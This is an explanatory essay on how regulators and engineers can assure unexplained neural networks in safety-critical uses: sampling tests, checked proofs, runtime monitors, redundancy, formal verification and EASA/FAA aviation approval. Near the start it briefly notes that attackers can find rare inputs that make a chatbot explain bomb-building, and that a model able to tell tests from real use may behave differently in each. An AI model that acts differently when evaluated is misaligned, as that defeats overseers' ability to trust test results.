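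Customers who use a model through an online service may not know when it changes. Outputs can also vary without a known change. When Yorke ran one set-up five times with the same settings, 5.4 per cent of the questions received a different label at least once.

### Nobody trying to make it fail

A failure rate weights each input by how often it occurs, whereas an attacker can deliberately choose rare inputs that cause failures. If one request in a million makes a chatbot explain how to build a bomb, ordinary users will hardly ever see it happen, but someone who finds that request can repeat it and post it online. Random tests cannot rule this out, because an engineer would have to show that no input produces the dangerous answer. Test results may also fail to carry over if a model can distinguish tests from real use, because it may behave differently in each.

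### Does testing need a causal theory?

Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Benchmarks* that testing deep learning models has a more basic flaw, because a test predicts future safety only if a causal theory links the two. A car that withstands a crash at 50 km/h should withstand one at any lower speed, because a slower crash involves less deceleration and so, by Newton's second law, less force. Drug trials similarly rely on theories about how body weight and other traits affect a dose. A deep learning model relies on features that nobody chose or can list, so regulators do not know which test cases are representative.

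Stanovsky and colleagues give the example of a talking toy that has to refuse dangerous requests. The toy responds correctly to all six requests a regulator tries. But the dangerous requests all contain the word "help" and the safe ones do not, so the toy may be refusing any request with that word. If so, it would comply with "provide instructions for building a bomb". The researchers conclude that nobody can currently know whether performance on a benchmark of any size indicates future behaviour. They would require a human to oversee every high-risk use, however well the model scores.

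This conclusion is too strong, because a regulator can estimate how often a system fails without knowing how it works, provided she tests it on a random sample of real requests. A pollster with a random sample can likewise estimate how a country would vote today without knowing why people vote as they do. Suppose the regulator picks 2,995 requests at random from those that children actually make to the toy. If the toy handles them all correctly, she can say with 95 per cent confidence that it mishandles fewer than one such request in 1,000, whatever features it relies on. If the "help" shortcut caused errors more often than that, the sample would very probably include one. The six requests were uninformative because somebody made them up. Conformal prediction also needs no theory of the model. Barber and colleagues note that it requires only that the tested and future cases be exchangeable,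 meaning that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference.

Stanovsky and colleagues anticipate part of this reply, answering that developers who keep modifying models until one passes will end up with a model that fits the quirks of the benchmark, even a hidden one. This is a good objection to reusing a test, but a regulator can draw a fresh sample after the developer has frozen the model, and can take failed attempts into account. Gadi Perl, one of these colleagues, later co-wrote the proposal for a statistical certificate in *Bounding the Black Box*.

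Causal theories can also be incomplete. In the 1990s, airbags killed American children in low-speed crashes they would otherwise have survived. Regulators could not infer this danger from Newton's law and learned of it from accidents.

Random sampling has limits, however. A test on requests sampled in March supports a claim about June only if June's requests will be similar, which the March sample cannot show. Before the toy goes on sale, there are no real requests to sample. A random sample is also likely to miss rare conditions. For example, a sample of 2,995 cases has a 74 per cent chance of missing a condition that arises once in 10,000. The sample still limits how much that condition can add to the overall failure rate, but this offers little reassurance if the failure would be a disaster.

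### What understanding adds

In all these situations, the regulator needs a reason to expect that untested cases will turn out like the tested ones. Sometimes that reason requires no knowledge of the model's weights. The engineer in the fog example can predict an error rate of 3.35 per cent for a town where nobody has tested the car, provided fog there affects the camera as it did in the test. She needs a modest causal theory of what makes the task harder, and she can check it with a few drives in fog.

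So far, knowledge of the model itself has been most useful for predicting failure. Once DeGrave and colleagues had swapped the markers, anyone could predict that the network would be unreliable at a hospital with a different style of marker, without seeing an image from that hospital. Predicting success is harder, because one overlooked shortcut can make the prediction wrong. The formulas for the two-neuron network make this possible, but nobody has an equally complete account of a network that reads camera images or X-rays. When such a network is used in conditions its tests did not cover, its makers have little reason to expect a correct answer, so safety depends on keeping it out of those conditions or limiting the harm when it is wrong.

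## How can checks around an unexplained system limit the harm it does?

A regulator who can't rule out wrong answers from a network can still ask what happens to them. Engineers can surround the network with conventional parts that reject a bad answer or override a dangerous command. The maker then has to justify those parts, which people designed and can explain, but doesn't have to claim as much about the network itself.

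### Checking the answer

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. Finding the two prime factors of a very large number can take months of computing, but anyone can confirm them by multiplying them together. This check works equally well whether the factors came from a mathematician, a neural network or a guess.

Computers can check some proofs that are too long for anyone to read closely. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof has 17 million lines, but it is written in Lean, a language in which a computer program checks every step against fixed rules of logic. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct.

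The certification covers four points, and checking them did not require knowing how Claude had found the argument. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly the vetted statement. Several proof checkers, written independently in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that one checker took about 28 minutes. Two of the checkers have themselves been proved unable to accept a false proof.

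The weak point of a checked proof is the statement being proved. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians, gives two lines of code that look like Fermat's Last Theorem: if n is at least 3, no natural numbers satisfy a<sup>n</sup> + b<sup>n</sup> = c<sup>n</sup>. But Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0<sup>3</sup> + 0<sup>3</sup> = 0<sup>3</sup>, so the statement is false. This mistake is harmless because Lean would reject any proof of a false statement, but a mistake that made the statement easier to prove than the real theorem would be worse.

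In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Xena found that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that the code had passed the proof checker could easily have assumed so. A proof checker can verify a proof, but validation, which here means confirming that the code states the intended theorem, still has to be done by people.

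A simple program can also check a delivery schedule against every driver's hours and every van's capacity. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, point out that analysis tools and simulators can often check plans, software and physical designs, however an AI system produced them. But an aerodynamic simulator might fail on an aeroplane whose left and right sides differ, because its developers never expected such a design. The only reliable way to check a business or military strategy may be to try it.

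Perception is the hardest case because a program can't confirm that a road is clear from the network's answer alone. It needs another way to observe the road. A partial check may still help. In the runway example, conventional software could reject four corners that don't form a possible runway shape, or that imply a position far from the one given by satellite navigation. This would catch large errors, but not errors smaller than the error in the satellite position.

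### A monitor with a simpler backup

A runtime monitor is a simpler component that watches a system in use and overrides it when it crosses a limit. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays inside a set block of airspace, known as a geofence. A network flies the aircraft, while conventional navigation and guidance systems keep it inside the geofence.

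Suppose the aircraft is a delivery drone flying straight at the boundary at its top speed of 20 metres a second. The backup can slow it by four metres a second every second, so it needs 50 metres to stop. The next check and the change of control could take half a second, which adds 10 metres, and the navigation system may be wrong by five. Several times a second, the monitor goes through these steps:

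1. It reads the drone's position and speed from the navigation system, not from the network.
2. It calculates the distance the backup would need to stop the drone, here 65 metres.
3. If the boundary is further away than that, it passes the network's command to the motors.
4. Otherwise, it blocks the command, and the backup brings the drone to a hover.

The monitor has to act while the backup can still succeed. If it waited until the drone reached the boundary, the drone could stop as much as 65 metres outside it.

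This safety argument requires the navigation error to stay within five metres, the backup to slow the drone as specified and the network to be unable to bypass the monitor. It does not depend on the network's weights, and engineers can establish all three conditions by conventional methods.

The backup is reliable, but it can't be used all the time because it can only stop the drone and make it hover. This keeps the drone inside its airspace but prevents it from delivering parcels. Engineers can verify the backup thoroughly because it does so little.

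Unnecessary interventions also cause problems. A car that brakes hard for no reason may cause a rear-end collision, and an emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor is disruptive and expensive. Nuclear plants therefore have a limitation system between the normal controls and the emergency shutdown. It brings the plant back into a safe range without stopping it, so the shutdown system rarely has to act.

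A safety filter is a monitor that adjusts a command instead of replacing it. Strawn and Sokol (2023), in *Certifiable Safety Techniques in Mobile Robots*, suggest probabilistic safety filters for certifying robots that move among pedestrians. Such a filter might use a region that has a 99.9 per cent chance of containing a pedestrian throughout the next second. If the network commands 1.5 metres a second and the region begins one metre ahead, the filter cuts the speed to just under one metre a second.

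With a new prediction every second, the pedestrian would still leave the predicted region three or four times an hour. Most of these errors would be harmless, since the pedestrian might step away from the robot. But the filter's guarantee depends on the accuracy of the prediction, and people may walk differently around a robot than they did in the data used to make the prediction.

### Two systems instead of one

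Where no simple backup exists, engineers can build a second complete system. The benefit depends on how independently the two systems fail, as Littlewood and Strigini found with programs written by different teams. If two runway detectors each missed the runway on one approach in 10,000 and failed fully independently, both would miss it on one approach in 100 million. Demonstrating that rate for a single detector would take about 300 million approaches.

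Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification, without discussing it with one another. The program had to decide from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more in 1984.

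Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99 per cent of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with the roughly 127 that independent failures would have produced.

Some pairs were much worse than this average. Version 8, from the University of Virginia, failed 323 tests, and version 20, from the University of California at Irvine, failed 936. If their failures had been independent, they would probably not have failed together even once in the million tests. But version 20 failed all 323 tests that version 8 failed, so a system that failed only when both versions did would have been no more reliable than version 8 alone.

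The students made similar mistakes without copying each other. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which is false when the computer rounds numbers. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two orders. About half of the faults involved two or more programs.

Supporters of the technique criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of misdescribing it. The study was limited, since it covered only one task, most of the programmers had little professional experience, and the longest program had 1,004 lines. But Knight and Leveson concluded only that redundancy may help much less than multiplying the versions' failure probabilities predicts, not that it is useless. Even one counterexample shows that an engineer can't simply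 assume the versions fail independently.

She can't easily demonstrate it either. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the assumption at the extreme reliability that life-critical systems need. For the two runway detectors, she would need the same 300 million approaches that the second detector was supposed to make unnecessary.

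Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports new interest in the technique, because language models have made extra versions of a program easy to produce. The eight GPT-4o set-ups in Yorke's experiment suggest that versions from a single model may share even more mistakes than the students' programs did. Two runway detectors trained on the same images would both be affected by any gaps in those images. Using different sensors is more promising, because fog affects a radar much less than a camera.

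Redundancy is also more useful if the system can do something safe when its parts disagree. Knight and Leveson describe how two programs controlled the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310. If the programs' outputs differed by too much, the system disconnected, and the crew could still land safely by other means. On a Swedish railway, the signals turned red if two programs disagreed. In both cases, nobody had to work out which program was right, but a mistake that both programs made would still have gone unnoticed.

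Multiplying the two failure probabilities is safer when one of the two parts is simple enough that it may have no design faults. Suppose the network would fly the drone across the boundary on one flight in 1,000, and an assessor is 99.9 per cent confident that the monitor and its backup are free of faults. If they are fault-free, they stop the drone every time, barring a hardware failure. If they have faults, she can assume the worst, that they fail whenever the network does. The overall chance of a crossing is then at most 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million flights. Difficult cases don't undermine this calculation, because a monitor without faults handles them too. Bloomfield and Rushby call such monitors "possibly perfect". The main difficulty is justifying 99.9 per cent confidence that the monitor and its backup have no faults.

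### Proving a property of the network

Testing checks one input at a time, whereas formal verification uses mathematics to check a whole range of inputs at once, and it doesn't require anyone to know what the weights mean. For example, the two-neuron network has neurons A = max(0, 20 − x) and B = max(0, x), and its output is A + 2B − 20. The requirement might be that the output must not exceed 50 metres for any position from −50 to 50.

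| Positions (x) | A | B | Limits on the output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −50 to 0 | 20 to 70 | 0 | 0 to 50 | Proved |
| 0 to 50 | 0 to 20 | 0 to 50 | −20 to 100 | Undecided, so split in two |
| 0 to 25 | 0 to 20 | 0 to 25 | −20 to 50 | Proved |
| 25 to 50 | 0 | 25 to 50 | 30 to 80 | False: the output is 80 at 50 metres |

The limits in the second row are too wide because they combine the highest value of A with the highest value of B, which never occur at the same position. Splitting the range into pieces reduces this error. A few lines of arithmetic then cover infinitely many positions and reveal the network's fault. In a large network, however, the number of pieces can grow exponentially.

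In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues used formal verification on 45 small networks, each with 300 neurons, that help aircraft avoid collisions. Each network's five inputs describe the aircraft's situation, including the distance, direction and speed of another aircraft, and its outputs score five possible instructions, from "clear of conflict" to a sharp turn. One of the ten properties they tried to verify is roughly that the network never chooses "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Checking one property on one network took from seconds to days, and some attempts never finished.

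The tools have improved since then. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the best of 13 tools settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94 per cent), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The main track included the collision-avoidance problems, each with a time limit of 116 seconds. The runner-up settled 3,108 problems, and its developers had built it in two months with an AI programming assistant.

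The 94 per cent doesn't mean that engineers can verify most networks, because the competitors voted on which problems to include in the main track, and almost a third of the problems concern sentence classifiers with only about 4,000 weights. Image networks are harder to verify. One image classifier in the competition's problem set labelled about 84 per cent of its test images correctly, but a leading tool could prove for only 66 per cent of the images that the label was right and would stay right if the brightness of each pixel changed by up to 1 per cent.

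Eight of the 13 tools also gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one, and the fourth-place tool gave 94. Ladner and colleagues would eventually like every tool to produce a proof that another program can check, as mathematicians do with Lean. Rounding can also cause errors, because many verification methods assume exact arithmetic and real computers don't use it. The two can give different results when an output is very close to the limit.

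Even a perfect tool could not prove that a network detects every pedestrian, because nobody can write this down as a property. Engineers can write the collision-avoidance properties because each input is a meaningful quantity, such as a distance or a speed, but a camera's inputs are pixel values. An engineer would need a formula that picks out every combination of pixels that shows a pedestrian, including people on crutches, in raincoats or half hidden behind a van, and she could then use that formula instead of the network.

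Engineers settle for proving narrower properties. In the competition's object-detection problems, the tool has to prove that the network still finds the object in a 52-by-52-pixel image after any small change to the pixels. A proof covers more altered images than anyone could test, but they all look nearly the same as the original. Another group of problems covers camera movements, some as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. Bloomfield and Rushby object that robustness of this kind "is not the topic we really care about", because a network can give the same wrong answer to every version of an image.

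In a more ambitious group of problems, a second network generates pictures of a car at a chosen distance. The tool checks whether the estimated distance is close enough to the chosen one for a whole range of these pictures. This is nearer to what a regulator wants to know, but the proof covers only pictures the second network can generate, and real roads may look different.

### When the monitor has to see

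Bloomfield and Rushby contrast two approaches to AI in critical systems. One, the trustworthiness perspective, is to make the AI component itself reliable enough through careful training, testing and analysis. The other, the dependability perspective, is to claim as little as possible for that component and rely on layers of protection around it, ending in parts that engineers can verify conventionally. Bloomfield and Rushby favour the second but accept that many systems need some of both, mainly because of perception.

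The drone's monitor works because satellite navigation gives the drone's position without machine learning. No equally simple instrument can locate every pedestrian around a car. If the car's monitor relies on the same information about the road as the network that drives the car, and that information omits a pedestrian, the monitor will not stop the car from hitting her, even if engineers have verified all of its rules.

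One alternative is a cruder sensor, such as a radar that detects large objects ahead and triggers the brakes. Engineers may be able to verify such a system with conventional methods, but it protects against only some dangers. Bloomfield and Rushby cite an American study that sorted road accidents into 37 categories, and tests in which automatic braking did nothing to prevent side-on collisions at junctions. A crude sensor also can't distinguish a concrete block from an empty cardboard box, so the car will sometimes brake unnecessarily.

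Engineers could instead give the monitor its own AI perception system, with different sensors and training data, but then they have to decide what happens when the two systems disagree. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was walking with a bicycle. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its radar and lidar (a laser scanner) classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else, and the software kept switching between these classifications and never correctly predicted her path. Manufacturers now have better ways to combine sensors, but Bloomfield and Rushby say that nobody yet knows how to assure them.

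One proposal for self-driving cars is to use several layers at once. A main AI system drives the car, a second one with different perception watches for danger, and a conventional emergency brake is the last resort. Suppose there is a cardboard box in the road. The main system recognises it and prepares to drive over it, which would trigger an abrupt emergency stop. The second system detects only an unknown obstacle, but early enough for the car to change lanes.

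This arrangement helps because each layer needs a different amount of evidence. The safety claim depends on the emergency brake, so engineers have to verify it most rigorously. The second AI system only has to make emergency braking rare enough for people to tolerate, and a feasible amount of testing could support this much weaker claim.

But the strong claim covers only the dangers that the emergency brake can detect and prevent. If a cyclist approaches from the side, the car still depends on its AI systems, and nobody can say exactly how much safer two of them are than one. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest covering more of these dangers with several backups, each for particular conditions. In slow traffic, for example, a radar could trigger the brakes, while on a motorway, cameras with conventional software could look further ahead and slow the car. Another component would have to recognise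 the conditions and choose the right backup, and engineers would have to verify that component too.

A human supervisor is not an easy substitute. Bloomfield and Rushby note that people who oversee automation tend either to ignore it or to trust it completely. The supervisor can also make mistakes, as when a remote worker wrongly told a Waymo car that a school bus did not have its signals on.

Manufacturers can also look for warning signs before anyone is hurt. If a safety case assumes a car stays at least a metre from pedestrians, the car can record every time it comes closer. Frequent violations by one car may mean a dirty sensor, while frequent violations across the fleet suggest a fault in the design or the safety case. These records also depend on the car's perception, so they will leave out any pedestrian it failed to detect.

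Sometimes it is easier to change the task. A driverless shuttle bus that shares a road with pedestrians has to recognise them. If the operator gives the bus a separate track that people and other vehicles can't enter, the bus no longer needs sophisticated AI perception, and engineers can protect it with conventional equipment.

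## How are aviation authorities approving learned systems?

The European aviation agency, EASA, and its US counterpart, the FAA, both accept that nobody can trace a network's weights to requirements, and both are starting with frozen models in functions whose failure would do little harm. EASA is writing general guidance first and emphasises evidence that applicants trained the model properly. The FAA is learning from individual projects and pays more attention to what the finished model does.

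### Evidence about the training

Much of the confidence in a conventional program comes from the process used to develop it, and EASA applies the same idea to training. Its term for this is learning assurance, systematic work to show that the developers have found and corrected the errors in the learning process. The finished model has to meet its requirements, perform well on new inputs (generalisation) and tolerate noisy or unusual ones (robustness). EASA described the aim as "opening the 'AI black box' as much as practicable" (Aviation Today, 2021).

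Engineers often draw the conventional process as a V, which goes down from requirements to code and back up through the tests. EASA adds a second V for the learning, so the whole process forms a W. For the runway detector, the steps would be roughly these:

1. The team writes the network's requirements and defines its operational design domain, such as daylight approaches to paved runways.
2. It collects and labels images, checks that they cover the domain, and divides them into separate sets for training, tuning and the final test.
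3. It trains the network and records how each version came about.
4. It tests the frozen network on images that played no part in training, including noisy and unusual ones.
5. It converts the network to run on the aircraft's computer and shows that the conversion has not made it less accurate.
6. It tests the installed network, then the guidance system, then the aircraft.

The first step, defining the domain, is harder than it looks because every later test depends on the definition. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) develops a procedure for this step and applies it to PYCASX, a collision-avoidance system that uses neural networks for compression. The resulting domain was more detailed than those other researchers had defined for the same task.

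In the fourth step, EASA wants a numerical limit on how much worse the model could perform on new data. This is difficult to provide because the theoretical limits for large networks are mostly too loose to be useful. Bezzecchi and colleagues expect applicants to combine extensive testing with theoretical analysis, and for now the testing will have to supply most of the evidence. EASA commissioned a two-year project called MLEAP to find practical methods. According to EASA's *Artificial Intelligence*, the contractors were Airbus Protect, the French measurement laboratory LNE and the company Numalis.

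Learning assurance does not require a regulator to trust the training. An applicant who wants credit for training tools that reliably produce safe models must qualify those tools by proving that they are dependable. EASA would rather applicants relied on the tools as little as possible and concentrated on the frozen model. In its 2026 conference paper, EASA takes a similar view of AI tools that aviation organisations use in their work. A tool may not need qualification if someone independently verifies everything it produces. Mathematicians apply the same reasoning when they accept a computer-checked proof without asking how anyone found it.

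### Explanations for engineers and pilots

EASA also requires some explanation of every safety-related application. It distinguishes development explainability, which is for engineers and auditors, from operational explainability, which is for pilots and air traffic controllers. EASA says that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough", and suggests that authorities ask whether the person could realistically do what is expected of them when something goes wrong.

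Bezzecchi and colleagues suggest that an applicant could meet the requirement by choosing a more interpretable type of model, extracting approximate rules from a network, or producing saliency maps. Saliency maps are the weakest evidence, since some barely change when researchers scramble the network's weights. EASA's definition requires an explanation to be reliable, so an assessor could reasonably ask for a test of faithfulness before accepting one.

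EASA's 2024 concept paper lists "limits to human comprehension of the ML application behaviour" among the challenges it addresses (ML is machine learning). When an applicant cannot fully understand a model, EASA expects extra safety measures to reduce the remaining risk. For the runway detector, these might include a runtime monitor that compares the position estimated from the camera with the satellite position, and a rule that the crew must abandon the landing if the two disagree. This is a sensible compromise, but EASA and the applicant still have to judge how much protection makes up for a given lack of understanding.

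The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants a stricter rule. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the association considers systems unsuitable if nobody can understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. The association also denies that the label "AI" justifies a lower level of understanding. Taken literally, this rule would exclude every large neural network from the functions it covers, because developers can record a network's inputs and outputs but can't yet explain most of the processing in between.

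EASA's extra measures also do not replace the other evidence an applicant must provide. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the agency will not lower a network's design assurance level merely because the network is part of a larger system. If the hazard analysis assigns the runway detector level C, the team has to produce level C evidence for it.

### Evidence about the finished model

US regulations already require aircraft equipment to perform its intended function and designers to reduce the effects of failure to an acceptable level. The FAA expects these rules to be adequate for frozen models, although the detailed guidance on software and hardware is inadequate. Where engineers can't list a network's possible faults, the FAA's roadmap suggests extensive stress testing of the network and additional tests of the system and the aircraft.

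In meetings with industry, the FAA has described six characteristics of a trained model. Bezzecchi and colleagues expect applicants will have to set requirements for each characteristic and then show that the installed system meets them. The two-neuron network illustrates how this would work. Its requirement extends to 50 metres on the right, but its data stop at 20 metres.

| Characteristic | Meaning | The two-neuron network |
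|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely the outputs match the expected outputs in the data | Exact, because the data stop at 20 metres |
| Behaviour | What the model outputs inside its operational design domain ("intended") and outside it ("unintended") | Outputs 40 at 30 metres, inside the domain, and 100 at 60 metres, outside it |
| Expected error | A statistical measure of the error in use | Zero for positions like those in the data, but 4.5 metres on average if all positions from −50 to 50 are equally likely |
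| Level of confidence | How much statistical confidence the evidence justifies | 2,995 correct tests support a failure rate below one in 1,000 at 95 per cent confidence, but only for positions like those tested |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when the input changes slightly | One metre for each metre of drift up to 20 metres, then two |
| Data completeness | Whether the data cover all valid inputs | No data for 30 of the 100 metres |

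The FAA's use of "intended" is confusing because the wrong answer at 30 metres counts as intended behaviour. But an engineer can measure all six characteristics without knowing why any weight has the value it does.

If the engineer uses only data that stop at 20 metres, the network's precision, expected error, confidence and sensitivity look excellent, and only the check on data completeness reveals the problem. That check is much harder for a camera, because the engineer has to know in advance which conditions matter. The FAA's approach therefore avoids having to explain the model but still requires a good understanding of the task.

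### An adviser on cruising altitude

The clearest American example is a function from Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, that recommends the best cruising altitude. The conventional algorithm takes a lot of computing, so Collins replaced it with a small neural network. The pilot decides whether to follow the recommendation, so the function is level D. Collins and the FAA chose this function so that they could work out what evidence to require without putting a flight at much risk.

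Collins began with a white paper that covered three subjects:

- the network's design, its intended use and its operational design domain
- the training data, how Collins had collected and prepared them, and the training procedure, including its tools and settings
- test results showing that the trained network met its requirements for accuracy and reliability.

The FAA and Collins then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the existing regulations. They recorded the agreement in an issue paper, which the FAA uses to settle new questions on a particular project. The issue paper applies to several Technical Standard Orders, the FAA's minimum standards for types of equipment. The network had to meet the usual level of rigour even though it was only one component of a larger piece of software.

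Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, conclude that manufacturers can certify new machine learning algorithms under existing processes. The case supports a narrower conclusion, because the issue paper settles only how Collins may show compliance, which is a necessary step toward approving a product. Their account gives no error rate or number of tests, so an outsider can't judge how demanding the evidence was.

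It was also an unusually easy case. The conventional algorithm could presumably supply the correct answer for as many test cases as Collins wanted. A poor recommendation might waste fuel, but the pilot could ignore it. The runway detector is harder to assure because no conventional program can reliably find the runway in every image, and a pilot close to the ground has little time to notice an error.

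The white paper suggests that EASA and the FAA differ less than their statements imply. Much of it describes the data and the training, which are the main subjects of EASA's learning assurance. The FAA may care most about the finished model, but in practice it also wanted to know how the model was trained and on what data.

### Intent, correctness and innocuity

The FAA and NASA are also considering a more general form of argument for software that existing standards don't cover. The applicant would have to show that the product has three overarching properties:

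- Intent: the behaviour that the developers have defined is correct and complete, judged against what people need from the product.
- Correctness: the product behaves as defined in all the operating conditions that the developers can foresee.
- Innocuity: any part of the product that the defined behaviour does not require has no unacceptable effect.

Intent is close to validation, and correctness is close to verification. The smoke alarm that failed to wake children satisfied correctness but not intent. Innocuity covers cases like the programmer's unnecessary third branch. A reviewer could point to that branch, but she can't tell which of a neural network's weights the task requires. She therefore has to consider what the whole network might do and whether the rest of the system would make it harmless.

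In a study for the FAA, *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) try out this kind of argument on a hypothetical system that steers an aircraft to the centre of the runway after touchdown. Cameras on the nose and both wings photograph the runway, neural networks estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centreline, and the flight management system and autopilot steer. The team had already used the three properties for a level D function. This time they assumed level A, the most demanding, to test the method more rigorously.

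Their argument links properties of the networks, such as accuracy, robustness and training data, to hazards for the whole aircraft. They analyse how the complete system, its image-processing part and the networks themselves could fail. They then write requirements to limit the damage an unpredictable network could do. A reviewer can challenge any premise in the argument, which is an advantage over a list of completed tasks.

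But the study mainly shows what such an argument would look like. When the team chose among four possible systems, they gave no weight to how much verification evidence already existed. They also say the method needs further work to be robust and practical. The hardest premise to support would be that the networks are accurate enough for level A. Testing alone could not establish this, and using three cameras would help little if the networks had all learned from images with the same gaps. The July 2026 report also states that it is not FAA policy.

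### A joint standard for levels C and D

The two authorities could converge through ED-324/ARP6983, a standard EUROCAE and SAE International have been drafting together. It follows the W-shaped process and treats the model and its data processing as a single unit, the "machine learning constituent". The number and rigour of its objectives depend on how much harm a failure could do. Although the standard describes a process, its drafting committee called the approach "performance-based" in a 2025 presentation and equated safety in machine learning with meeting performance thresholds and keeping errors within accepted limits (SAE International and EUROCAE).

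The standard is not yet available. Its target date slipped from June 2026 to the third quarter, according to EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), and then to 31 December. EUROCAE lists the working group's next meeting for 7 December.

Even when the standard appears, engineers will have to do a conventional hazard analysis first, and they will not be able to use it if the result is level A or B. The committee says this limit guards against the uncertainties of a new technology. The limit is also close to the point where testing becomes impractical. Guidance for large aeroplanes gives a maximum rate per flight hour for each severity of failure, and the formula for failure-free tests converts each rate into an amount of testing.

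| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Maximum rate per flight hour | Failure-free hours for 95 per cent confidence | Time with 100 copies running continuously |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | Minor | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 30 hours |
| C | Major | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 4 months |
| B | Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 34 years |
| A | Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 3,400 years |

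Regulators normally assess software by its development process rather than by these rates. But if a network's designers can't explain it, approval has to depend more on measured performance. A developer with a good simulator could plausibly finish the tests for level C, but not for level B.

The levels also depend on the aircraft. The FAA suggests that level D may be appropriate for a small drone even when a failure could cause loss of control. Drones could therefore give regulators experience with learned systems that do more than advise a pilot.

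Once published, the standard will still need formal recognition from each authority. DO-178C can be used in both Europe and the United States because EASA and the FAA have both recognised it. EASA has said that it will recognise the new standard only if it still covers both aircraft and air traffic systems, addresses the whole process, and reflects a wide range of industry practice. The FAA is concerned that the standard focuses too much on the development process and too little on the deployed model. If the authorities do not agree, manufacturers may have to prepare two sets of evidence for the same network.

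EASA accepted a comparable EUROCAE document, on hybrid-electric engines, as a proposed means of compliance about ten months after publication. At a similar pace, it might recognize the machine learning standard in late 2027, although it has already referred to the draft in its proposed rules.

### Rules and approvals so far

EASA published those proposed rules on 10 November 2025 as NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment that is open to public comment. The notice responds to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems (EASA). It sets general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Bailey (2025) reports in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that it also leaves room for "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas".

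Comments on EASA's first proposal closed in March 2026. The agency had not published its responses by September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). It also plans a second proposal, which will apply the general framework to particular parts of aviation. EASA had intended to issue this in 2026, but in September Ryan still described it as forthcoming.

The concept paper goes further than the rules. Its proposed third issue, released on 3 June 2026, adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and knowledge. It also covers what EASA calls Level 3, or advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent. These numbered levels describe how much a system does by itself and are separate from the design assurance levels A to E. Comments closed on 12 August (EASA), and the agency's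 consultation page still lists the issue as "proposed" (EASA).

EASA and the FAA both handle applications case by case, although EASA has written far more general guidance. For a given project, EASA sets special conditions or records the agreed requirements in a certification review item, much as the FAA does with an issue paper.

Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA to issue its first formal approvals by the end of 2025. EASA's summary of its work, written for the September 2026 conference, lists guidance, research and proposed rules but no approved system. The summary may have left out an approval, but the public evidence so far consists of agreed methods and trial applications, with no record of learned systems in service.

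The FAA's roadmap sets out principles and leaves the detailed evidence to individual projects. The agency says it will update the roadmap as it gains experience.

### How much each approach depends on explanation

EASA relies more on explanation than the FAA does. It requires explainability and distinguishes what engineers need from what pilots need. The FAA's six characteristics do not include explanation. The FAA does want pilots to understand a system's modes, normal operation and malfunctions, but it would address this through its existing rules on human factors and automation.

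In practice, neither EASA nor the FAA requires a complete explanation of a model's weights for approval. EASA accepts additional protection when that explanation is missing, and the FAA asks for measurements that don't depend on it. They would differ mainly in how they treated an applicant who had good test results but could say little about how the model worked. EASA would expect the applicant to try to explain the model and to add protection where the explanation fell short. The FAA would focus on whether the tests covered the operational design domain.

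Requiring developers to attempt an explanation has some value even if the explanation is incomplete. Saliency maps helped DeGrave and colleagues find a shortcut in their X-ray models. A developer who studies a runway detector might discover that it relies on the surrounding fields, and could then test it at an airport in a desert. But finding no shortcut is only weak evidence that none exists, and EASA should not accept it in place of a missing test.

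Neither approach yet allows approval of a learned system whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. EASA initially excludes levels A and B, and says it will reconsider as the methods improve. The FAA wants to start with less critical functions, and the standards committee has not agreed on any guidance for levels A and B. Failures at these levels must be so rare that testing cannot show the requirement is met, and explanations of large networks are too incomplete to supply the missing evidence. For now, an aircraft maker who wants a network to help with such a function has to base the critical safety claim on conventional parts.

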